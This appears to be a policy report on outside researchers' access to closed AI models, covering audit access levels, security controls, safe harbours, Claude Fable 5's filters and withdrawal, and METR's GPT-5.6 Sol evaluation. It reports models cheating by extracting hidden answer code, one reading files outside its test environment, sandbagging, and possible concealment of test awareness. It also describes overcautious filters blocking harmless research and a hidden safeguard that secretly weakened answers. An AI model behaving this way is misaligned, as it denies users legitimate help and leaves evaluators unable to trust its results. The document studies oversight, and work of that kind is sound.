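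| Inspecting | Read parameters, activations and gradients | Interpretability, and some work on resistance to attacks | Theft of the model, accidental leaks |
| Modifying | Change parameters or activations and watch the effect | Interpretability | Removing safeguards, planting backdoors |
| Background information | Study training data, earlier versions, related models and design details | Explaining why a model behaves as it does | Rebuilding the model's capabilities, accidental leaks |

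The high ratings for fine-tuning and modifying need some qualification. Hurel and colleagues are partly concerned that a tampered model would affect everyone who uses it afterwards, but a researcher who fine-tunes a separate copy doesn't change the public version. The copy may still answer dangerous requests, so the host has to control access to it and delete it when the project ends.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" with five features beyond ordinary sampling:

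- more information about each model;
- output probabilities and a choice of sampling methods;
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out;
- fine-tuning;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

They left out inspecting and modifying model internals because this access is sensitive and the methods that use it were immature. That excludes most interpretability research, the field that needs the deepest access. In 2023, an interviewee said that no interpretability technique was practical on the largest models, but researchers have since extracted features from Llama 3.1 405B, which weakens the argument about immaturity. The security concern remains, since someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can approximate its weights.

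### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

By 2024, several governments wanted outside audits of AI systems, often without specifying how much access auditors should have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that the level of access strongly affects what an audit can find. Auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs can test just a tiny share of possible inputs, so they may miss a failure with a rare trigger. They can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

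With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to find which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, and they can disturb its activations directly. They can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. Sample conversations can show that it does so, but can hardly show that it never will. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internals would be stronger evidence that the model wasn't tailoring its answers to them.

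The case rests on a review of earlier research, and some of that evidence is weaker for language models. Gradient-based attacks are the dominant method in image recognition but are harder to apply to text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They also report that researchers developed several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, then transferred them. They count this in favour of white-box methods, but it also means an outsider with an open model and an ordinary account can get some of the benefit.

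*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box audits, which show how a system would behave in practice, work for any design and carry fewer security risks. It calls black-box access the necessary minimum but does not settle when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since the minimum may not be enough.

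How much access an evaluator needs depends on the conclusion they want to draw. They can show that a model can plan a cyberattack by getting it to plan one, which doesn't require access to its internals. Showing that it can't is much harder, because the evaluator may have written poor prompts, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model and inspecting its internals can reduce these doubts. Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access is therefore persuasive for audits meant to establish that a model is safe, but less so for studies looking for dangers. Developers can address their complaint about filters without granting white-box access, by switching the filters off for testers.

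According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. Its advantages have been demonstrated only on open models, and it is uncertain how much more evaluators would find in a closed model with white-box access than without it.

### Three access levels

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to the code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

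| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including versions without refusals, the model's written reasoning and the option to disable classifiers | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and classifier responses | Adds activations, gradients and custom training goals |
| Information | Instructions the developer gives the model, broad facts about training data, details of safeguards | Adds evaluation methods and more settings | Adds detailed training data, full internal test reports and safety datasets |
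| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Major advances, or when a release depends on the results |

Time may be more neglected than information or model access. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed. Extra information is also less useful to a team with no time to study it. Information can't fully replace model access, since a backdoor can be very hard to find from outside even with the whole training dataset.

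Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without much security risk. They acknowledge that they worked from public information and that others may interpret the code differently. Their labels are a little imprecise. They describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes the design of a developer's filters and refusal rules, which they classify elsewhere as substantial disclosure.

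Project C evaluates a closed model with its safeguards off. It needs only AL1, the lowest level on the scale, which includes versions without refusals or classifiers, but none of the public programmes offers this level in its published terms.

Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put "safety control modification" at AL2 or AL3. The difference probably lies in who removes the safeguards. If the developer supplies a version with the safeguards already removed, project C's team only sends prompts, which is AL1. If the team must remove the refusals itself by fine-tuning, it needs AL2. A public programme should ask for the developer's version, which is easier to secure and requires less work from researchers. The team would have a good reason to seek AL2 only if it found no dangerous ability and wanted to be more confident that none existed.

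The code may already help such projects in Europe. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, for monitoring after release. An academic team would presumably still have to persuade the developer that it qualified as an evaluator.

The three levels leave out the right to publish, which project C also needs. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not guarantee that right. An evaluator could have AL3 access and still be unable to publish its findings. A programme that adopted the scale should add publication as a fourth dimension.

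### Security requirements for outside evaluators

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including staff of leading AI companies, and held three workshops in late 2025. They identified seven kinds of risk:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- tampering;
- bypassed safeguards;
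- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Google supported the project, so a company with an interest in strict security helped to pay for the advice. The risk ratings are also expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical. One of their real examples is LLaMA, a model that Meta distributed to approved researchers in 2023. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak supports Shevlane's preference for keeping the file, but it is little evidence of the danger of letting researchers query a model on the developer's own servers.

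The recommended controls begin before access is granted, with vetting the people involved and assessing the evaluator's security. During testing, evaluators should use hardware security keys, have only the access they need and work in sessions that are logged and reviewed. Anyone working with the weights should do so inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that prevents copying. Credentials should expire automatically, and contracts should require evaluators to destroy data they no longer need. Evaluators should also report breaches, and should tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within an agreed number of hours. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical controls and divide responsibility for most of the others between developers and evaluators.

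For project C, the login needs the most protection. Hurel and colleagues rate stolen credentials as a medium risk when users can only query a model, but they don't separately rate the risk for a model that doesn't refuse requests. A thief could use such a model to get help with an attack. Hardware keys, a short access period and query limits would reduce this risk at little cost.

Other controls are harder for small teams to meet. A three-person lab can buy security keys, but it may struggle to screen staff and pass a formal security assessment for each developer. Some controls could also weaken an evaluator's independence. If the developer reviews the session logs, it can see which weaknesses the team is looking for. A duty to report dangerous capabilities to the developer is sensible, but the developer could use it to delay bad news unless there is a deadline for publication.

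### Safe harbours for researchers

Many researchers test closed models as ordinary customers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including attempts to bypass safeguards. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

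It is harder to say how much research these rules have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues, and acknowledge that this left out people the rules had deterred entirely.

One proposal is that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company agrees not to sue under its terms of service, anti-hacking law or the American ban on bypassing digital locks. The other is a technical safe harbour, in which it agrees not to penalise researchers' accounts and offers an appeal if it does so by mistake. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and leave private data alone. They may also have to keep a flaw's details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company can't be the sole judge of whether someone acted in good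 faith.

One of the main objections, which Longpre and colleagues raise themselves, is that malicious users could pretend to be researchers. They reply that protection depends on conduct, so anyone who breaks the rules loses it. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company that waits for a review may leave an attacker online. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, though they warn that this could fail if companies chose only a few partners.

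A company also can't protect anyone from criminal charges. In some places, generating certain images is illegal whatever the purpose, and only governments can make exceptions. American law protects security researchers better than people who study AI for other reasons. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, bypassing digital locks for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

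More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, but companies have been slow to adopt safe harbours. OpenAI extended its existing one to academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. However, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard set of protections that companies can adopt, as described in SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

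A safe harbour would give project C only a fallback. The team could try to get past the commercial version's safeguards without fear of losing its account. But if the model failed a test, the team wouldn't know whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards had held. The proposal is more useful to researchers testing whether the safeguards work.

### What a public body could adopt

A public programme could act as an intermediary between developers and researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest NAIRR for a pilot. Developers would give access keys to a trusted organisation, and it would decide which researchers could use them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. An intermediary would reduce a company's influence over who gets to test its models. That influence is a weakness of NAIRR's matching committee. However, the intermediary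 would be responsible for any misuse of its keys, which could make it as cautious as the companies. NAIRR would also have to start asking applicants about misuse.

Vetting by a public body would be useful even if developers kept the final decision. The body could check a team's identity and security once, and several developers could accept the result, which would save small labs a lot of repeated work. Bucknall and Trager recommend giving more sensitive access only to more trusted researchers. A programme could apply this with a quick check for ordinary API credits and a fuller one for access to a model without refusals. In Britain, the AI Security Institute is better suited to the fuller check than UKRI, whose Gateway route relies on one light-touch review.

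A secure facility would mainly help researchers who need to inspect or modify a model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. A government could host the weights itself, but that would create another copy for someone to steal. It could instead provide secure rooms from which researchers reach a model on the developer's servers. Researchers could also write their code using a mock version of the model, and the developer would then run that code on the real one. NDIF already runs outsiders' experiments remotely on open models. Any of these options would take time and money, and project C doesn't need them, so a programme with a limited budget shouldn't start with them.

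The cheapest option is to make better terms a condition of partnership. For project C, a company would have to:

- provide a version without refusals or classifiers to approved teams;
- keep that version available until the project ends;
- accept a fixed period for removing dangerous details, with no veto over conclusions;
- promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow the rules;
- stay out of decisions about projects that test its own models.

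Whether companies would agree depends on what they get in return. A donor of free credits can withdraw them, but a government has more leverage over companies that need its computers. Britain's Sovereign AI fund, for example, could require the startups that use its GPU hours to give approved evaluators AL1 access and the right to publish. That would not affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which have plenty of their own computing power, so a government would need to use legislation or its purchasing contracts with them.

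## Closed models on their developers' terms in 2026

Few of these proposals bind developers yet, so researchers who study closed models mostly get whatever access developers choose to offer. Those offers changed often in 2026, sometimes within days. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, began to change on June 10 and withdrew on June 12, before it returned in July.

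### Three visible filters

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend critical software, and released Fable 5 to everyone with extra safeguards. The most important of these are classifiers that screen requests. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects that would trigger them:

- cybersecurity, including most offensive work;
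- biology and chemistry, where Anthropic expected to catch most requests;
- distillation of Claude into rival models.

When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The API blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason, but customers could switch on automatic rerouting, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Researchers need to know whether flagged requests are blocked or rerouted, because a blocked request leaves an obvious gap in the data, while the answer to a rerouted request can be mistaken for one from the model under study unless the team checks its logs.

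Anthropic made the filters overcautious so it could release the model sooner. It said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and accepted that some blocked requests would be harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that, the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

### The hidden limit on AI development

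Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page system card but did not mention it in the launch post. The safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier models, such as designing AI chips or building systems for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Fable 5 would give users who made such requests a weaker answer without telling them.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, which Anthropic later replaced. The possible methods were rewriting the user's prompt, light fine-tuning, and steering vectors, which adjust a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

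Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. A technical limit would also affect people who ignored its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

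Critics attacked both the secrecy and the limit itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

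Anthropic apologised on June 10 and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding it. Anthropic said that a visible filter takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said it could target an invisible filter more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms.

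A hidden filter is harder to evade, since people who can see when a filter triggers can reword their requests until it doesn't. But honest users could not tell a weakened answer from the model's best effort. Anthropic conceded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false positives. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

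The 0.03% estimate is a poor measure of the effect on researchers, because most of Claude's traffic has nothing to do with building AI. If 1% of requests concerned AI research and all the affected requests were among them, the limit would have affected 3% of those requests. The share would have been higher for teams that train their own models.

The hidden limit was worse for evaluators than a refusal. The ability to speed up AI research is one of the capabilities that most worry safety researchers. If a team had tried to measure it in Fable 5, the safeguard could have lowered the score, and the team might have reported that score as the model's real ability. A team that had read page 13 would have known that some of its results were unreliable but could not have told which ones were.

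### Effects on independent benchmarks

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) collected the experiences of several testing organisations. Vals AI, which runs both public and private benchmarks, scored Fable 5 in two ways. One score included the answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a filter's large effect on one of them.

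Other testers also triggered the filters more often than Anthropic's figure for ordinary sessions might suggest. Artificial Analysis, which compares models on a composite of ten tests, recorded rerouting on about 8% of tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, the filters rerouted about 35% of tasks. Opus 4.8 sometimes took over halfway through a task, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate on rerouted tasks was 17.6%. The rerouting rates count tasks, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's share of sessions, but they suggest that technical research triggers the filters much more than everyday use does.

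Anthropic also required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days so that it could detect misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had promised not to train on the retained data, but the foundation would have had to rely on that promise, and a private test is only useful while its questions stay secret.

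Switching the filters off for testers would not answer every question either. A team studying what a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do needs to test the unfiltered model, but the public cannot use that version. Someone deciding whether to buy Fable 5 for laboratory work needs scores from the filtered model, which can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

### What safety researchers said was blocked

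*Model access for third-parties* (2026), a forum post written around the time of the withdrawal, argued that outsiders working on AI safety should have the same models as company employees. Its author did not expect safeguards to be a major obstacle and had not seen safety researchers complain about refusals, but several commenters then complained about them.

One commenter said that cyber safeguards had been a "huge issue" for work on AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. The problem also affected Opus 4.8, so falling back to the older model would not always help. Another commenter found Fable 5 unusable for research involving pretraining, even with toy models. A strategy researcher who was mostly reviewing documents reported being blocked fairly often.

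Another commenter had used about two million tokens (the word fragments that models process) on interpretability work with small models, both trained and untrained, without being blocked. This commenter suspected that earlier material in a long conversation caused some refusals and that starting a new conversation would avoid them.

These reports come from people who chose to comment, most of whom did not know which filter had stopped them. They are good evidence that the filters interrupted some safety work, but not of how much. The commenter who struggled with pretraining had also stopped using Fable 5 for that work because they feared hidden sabotage. That loss would not appear in refusal statistics, and because it came from the secrecy, it could continue after Anthropic had fixed the filter.

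The ban on building competing products is similarly unclear. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop products that compete with its own, and list developing or training AI models as an example. The clause can be read narrowly to cover only commercial rivals, but a literal reading could include anyone who trains a model with Claude's help, such as project A's team, which trains small networks and uses Claude to grade the results.

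Anthropic is unlikely to take action against such a team. The system card describes the related classifiers as narrow, and Anthropic expected them not to affect most AI research. But a university's lawyers have to read the contract their researchers accept, and a safety group that develops a better training method may well publish something a competitor can use. API customers agree to separate commercial terms, so a research group should check both sets.

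### The withdrawal and return

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them, but it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the cyber safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

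Anthropic's tests cast doubt on how serious this was. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted its product back on sale. The government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were very strong.

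Researchers regained access to the model on July 1, after 19 days without it. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also made the model slightly more restrictive by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which are a large part of most AI research.

The nationality rule would have been particularly awkward for universities. Even if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, a laboratory in California would have lost access for its non-American students. The American pilot's terms gave applicants for model credits no reason to expect such a rule.

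### How the filters changed

Anthropic narrowed some of the filters over the summer. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the biggest reduction in August. Most of the other changes came with Fable 5.1 in September, and the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them.

| Subject | At launch in June | By September |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Rerouted offensive work and much defensive work | About 60% fewer interventions per session; allows finding vulnerabilities but not developing exploits |
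| Biology and chemistry | Rerouted most requests | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks; still reroutes professional research |
| Distillation | Rerouted suspected attempts | Stricter limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation |
| Frontier model development | Hidden weakening, then visible rerouting | No change announced with Fable 5.1 |
| Data retention | 30 days for everyone | Zero retention available to eligible business customers |

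These changes help ordinary users more than researchers who study dangerous capabilities. Doctors and students gained most from the biology update, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. A security researcher could now use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in source code, but not to test whether the flaw was exploitable, which evaluations of hacking ability often need to measure.

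Anthropic's restriction against distillation could make some safety research harder. New API accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier turns while keeping the transcript of its earlier reasoning, because distillers had used this technique to extract that reasoning. Researchers also edit a model's past answers to see how it reacts. Existing accounts kept the feature for the time being, but Anthropic plans to apply the restriction to all users of future models.

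### Routes for vetted users

Anthropic now relaxes some safeguards for users it has checked. Its Cyber Verification Program offers certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive security work, and Anthropic said in September that it would soon add Mythos models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 for biological research and leaves all other safeguards in place. The programme has enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. OpenAI has a similar cyber programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

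Anthropic named no equivalent programme for AI research in its September announcement, and a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* could not recall one at either company. Oddly, an alignment group that keeps triggering the filter on model development has no published place to apply for permission, though a security company can apply to study hacking.

Defining who should qualify for such a programme is harder. A hospital laboratory can show that it does medical research, but no clear boundary separates making models safer from making them better. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, does both. However, Anthropic's stated concern is much narrower. It wants to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems, and a university group working with a one-billion-parameter model is not building one.

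The cyber programme might meet some of Project C's needs if the team could present its evaluation as defensive work. The team would then face fewer cyber blocks on the models covered, but the programme does not guarantee a version that never refuses. It would not help with an evaluation of biological or AI research capabilities.

### What METR got

Established evaluators can get much more access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that outside evaluators may test versions with or without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. One such evaluator saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but it shows why outside testing is useful.

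The fullest public account of this kind of access is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards, its raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), a setup guide, answers to METR's questions about risk, and information about incidents inside the company.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

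- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Access without safeguards let METR rule out refusals as an explanation for failure, but it still needed better tests and had to rely on some of OpenAI's own evidence.

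METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour. It also warned that a later model that appeared to behave better might only have learned to hide its bad behaviour. METR thought an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a related finding by Apollo Research, another safety group with early access. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have recognized tests less often, or recognized them without mentioning it. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the model's written reasoning alone may not be enough to tell which is right.

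Outsiders often don't know how much access evaluators have. In the forum discussion, a commenter who appeared to work at METR said that METR had not publicly stated its levels of access, except for models whose evaluations it had already published. The same commenter thought that always having to test Fable 5 behind its safeguards would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". Another commenter said that Apollo did not have access to Fable 5 without the strict classifiers on AI research.

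Some commenters thought evaluators had good reason to keep quiet about special access, since publicity could attract hackers or lead other groups to pester the companies. Others were dismayed that safety organisations might avoid complaining about restrictions on a public model. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for future help has a reason to be tactful, even if no contract requires it.

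### The UK institute and the White House

The AI Security Institute looked like the best-placed public body to obtain closed models for British researchers. Its early access to Fable 5 proved valuable. An external bug bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. According to the launch post, the institute made progress towards one in a brief initial session.

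In September that access became less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22. A senior US official said this was already policy for every new frontier model from an American company.

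The reports describe a request to delay access, not a permanent ban. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions when the article appeared, and it is unclear how long the institute had to wait. A delay can still seriously weaken this kind of testing, because if a model goes on sale before the institute sees it, any flaw the institute finds is already available to attackers.

OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the American government's request, after sharing their participation with officials (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). Together with the export controls on Fable 5, this shows that access depends on the American government as well as the developer. A British programme could negotiate excellent terms with OpenAI, and officials in Washington could still delay its researchers' access.

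### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, after news that the company's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face. On November 16 the company announced the first stage, in which staff from four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, would become embedded assessors. In principle this could meet METR's need for deep access to internal systems.

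According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo disclosed that its assessors could speak freely only with employees OpenAI had approved. If anyone else approached them, they would have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the sharpest criticism, saying that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to staff helps outsiders find out what they have missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had made a similar case for outside assessment, describing it as protection against blind spots.

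OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use a process to get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

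Both sides may be right, because they are describing different things. Access to an unreleased model and information about its training is valuable, and few outsiders have had it. But it mostly helps assessors answer questions they already know to ask. An employee worried about a skipped test could contact an assessor only with the company's knowledge, which is a strong reason to stay silent. The approved list therefore weakens the programme most where an independent assessor could be most useful.

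The pilot also does little for academic researchers. It places selected organisations inside one company to check its safety work. A university group with its own question about GPT-6 would still have to use the public API.

### What follows for programmes that hand out credits

The American pilot's credits appear to buy an ordinary commercial service, and the events of 2026 show how much such a service can change during a single project. Credits also don't necessarily buy access to a company's best model. Anthropic offers scientists in any field up to $50,000 in credits per project, but when it expanded the scheme in 2026, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models.

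Filters could affect even project A, whose team makes 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude for grading. If a filter caught 1% of those calls, 500 to 800 grades would be missing or come from a different model. The affected grades would probably cluster around features related to biology or hacking, which a safety researcher may particularly want to understand. The team could avoid this by using a less restricted model for all its grading, but it would have to know about the problem before grading began.

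A public programme should therefore require companies to identify the model that produced each answer and never to weaken an answer secretly. Anthropic has already accepted this principle for Fable 5, so it would find it hard to refuse. The programme should also ask for notice of major changes to filters and publish the data retention rules with the offer. A team with a private test set could then choose another model before applying.

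Some interruptions will come without notice, as the export controls did. A team with a three-month allocation would have lost about a fifth of it while Fable 5 was unavailable. Programmes can't prevent these interruptions, but they can extend deadlines automatically and let researchers spend their credits with more than one developer.

A public programme could help most with the missing route for AI safety research. Its staff already check applicants' identities and projects, and they know how much computing time each team has been given. On the earlier estimate for Pythia-1B, the largest Gateway award in Britain could train five or six one-billion-parameter models. An award of that size is good evidence that a team is not building a frontier model, though the team could have other hardware. A company could accept the programme's approval as grounds for relaxing its filter on AI development,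 and confirm in writing that the funded work does not breach its ban on competing products.

None of this would give project C a model without safeguards. For that, a programme would still need the stronger terms proposed for controlled access. Until it has those terms, the programme should describe its credits as access to a filtered commercial product. It should also keep funding work on open-weight models, which these interruptions do not affect.

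## Rules that older shared research facilities developed

A public programme that wanted to start vetting AI safety projects could borrow much of its procedure from statistical offices, funders of pathogen research and national laboratories. These institutions have spent decades setting terms for work that people could misuse or exploit for private gain. The task force that planned NAIRR drew on this experience in 2023, but only to protect confidential data.

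### Confidential data and the Five Safes

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) developed the Five Safes in the 2000s to decide when researchers could use detailed records about people and businesses. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Regulatory guidance* describes the framework as an accessible way to make and explain such decisions. It asks about:

- **projects:** whether the use is appropriate, ethical and good for the public;
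- **people:** whether the users have the right skills and training;
- **settings:** where they will work and what protects the data there;
- **data:** what the owner has removed that could identify someone;
- **outputs:** whether the results could reveal anything confidential.

HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* calls these "adjustable controls rather than binary settings", so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The Five Safes website gives the example of a file for public release. The owner can't choose who downloads it, so all the protection has to come from anonymising the data. In a secure environment, the owner controls who gets in and what leaves, so they can offer much more detailed records.

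The Digital Economy Act 2017 made accreditation a legal requirement for research on de-identified records that public bodies share under the act. A researcher goes through four stages:

1. **Personal accreditation.** This involves a course on handling confidential data, which the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) also makes the minimum for using its health research platform. Accreditation takes three to five weeks, according to *Researcher approvals and training*. People with less experience can get provisional status and work under a fully accredited colleague.
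2. **Project approval.** The secure environment sends the application to a national panel. Three members consider it, at least one of them independent, as the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* explains.
3. **Analysis.** The researcher works in an accredited environment on records from which staff have already removed direct identifiers.
4. **Release.** The environment's operator checks anything the researcher wants to keep or publish.

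The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) contains several provisions that a computing programme could copy. It explicitly counts research that challenges existing findings as in the public interest. Applicants should consider whether a less burdensome source would answer their question. The authority must keep its decisions free from organisational and personal interests, and applicants can appeal. The American pilot's matching committee, which includes company representatives, has no comparable published safeguard.

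By July 2026 the system had accredited more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects in 12 environments, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* (2026). These figures show that researchers will put up with training, panels and output checks to get data they can't find elsewhere, but not how many leaks the checks prevented or how many researchers gave up.

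### What happened without an output check

Better evidence comes from UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers. It had a secure platform but did not check what researchers took out of it. In April 2026 it found three listings on a Chinese shopping website offering its data for sale.

UK Biobank (2026) traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account, then exported records about individual participants. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It banned the institutions involved and closed the platform to everyone until it could check outputs.

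The panel never saw the people who took the data, so the vetting of people and projects had not failed in the usual sense. An output check could still have stopped them. *Trust without safeguards*, an article from the BMJ's publisher, argues that mature systems separate access to data from release of results because researchers are not experts in disclosure risk. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* notes that most secure environments for health data already had output checks.

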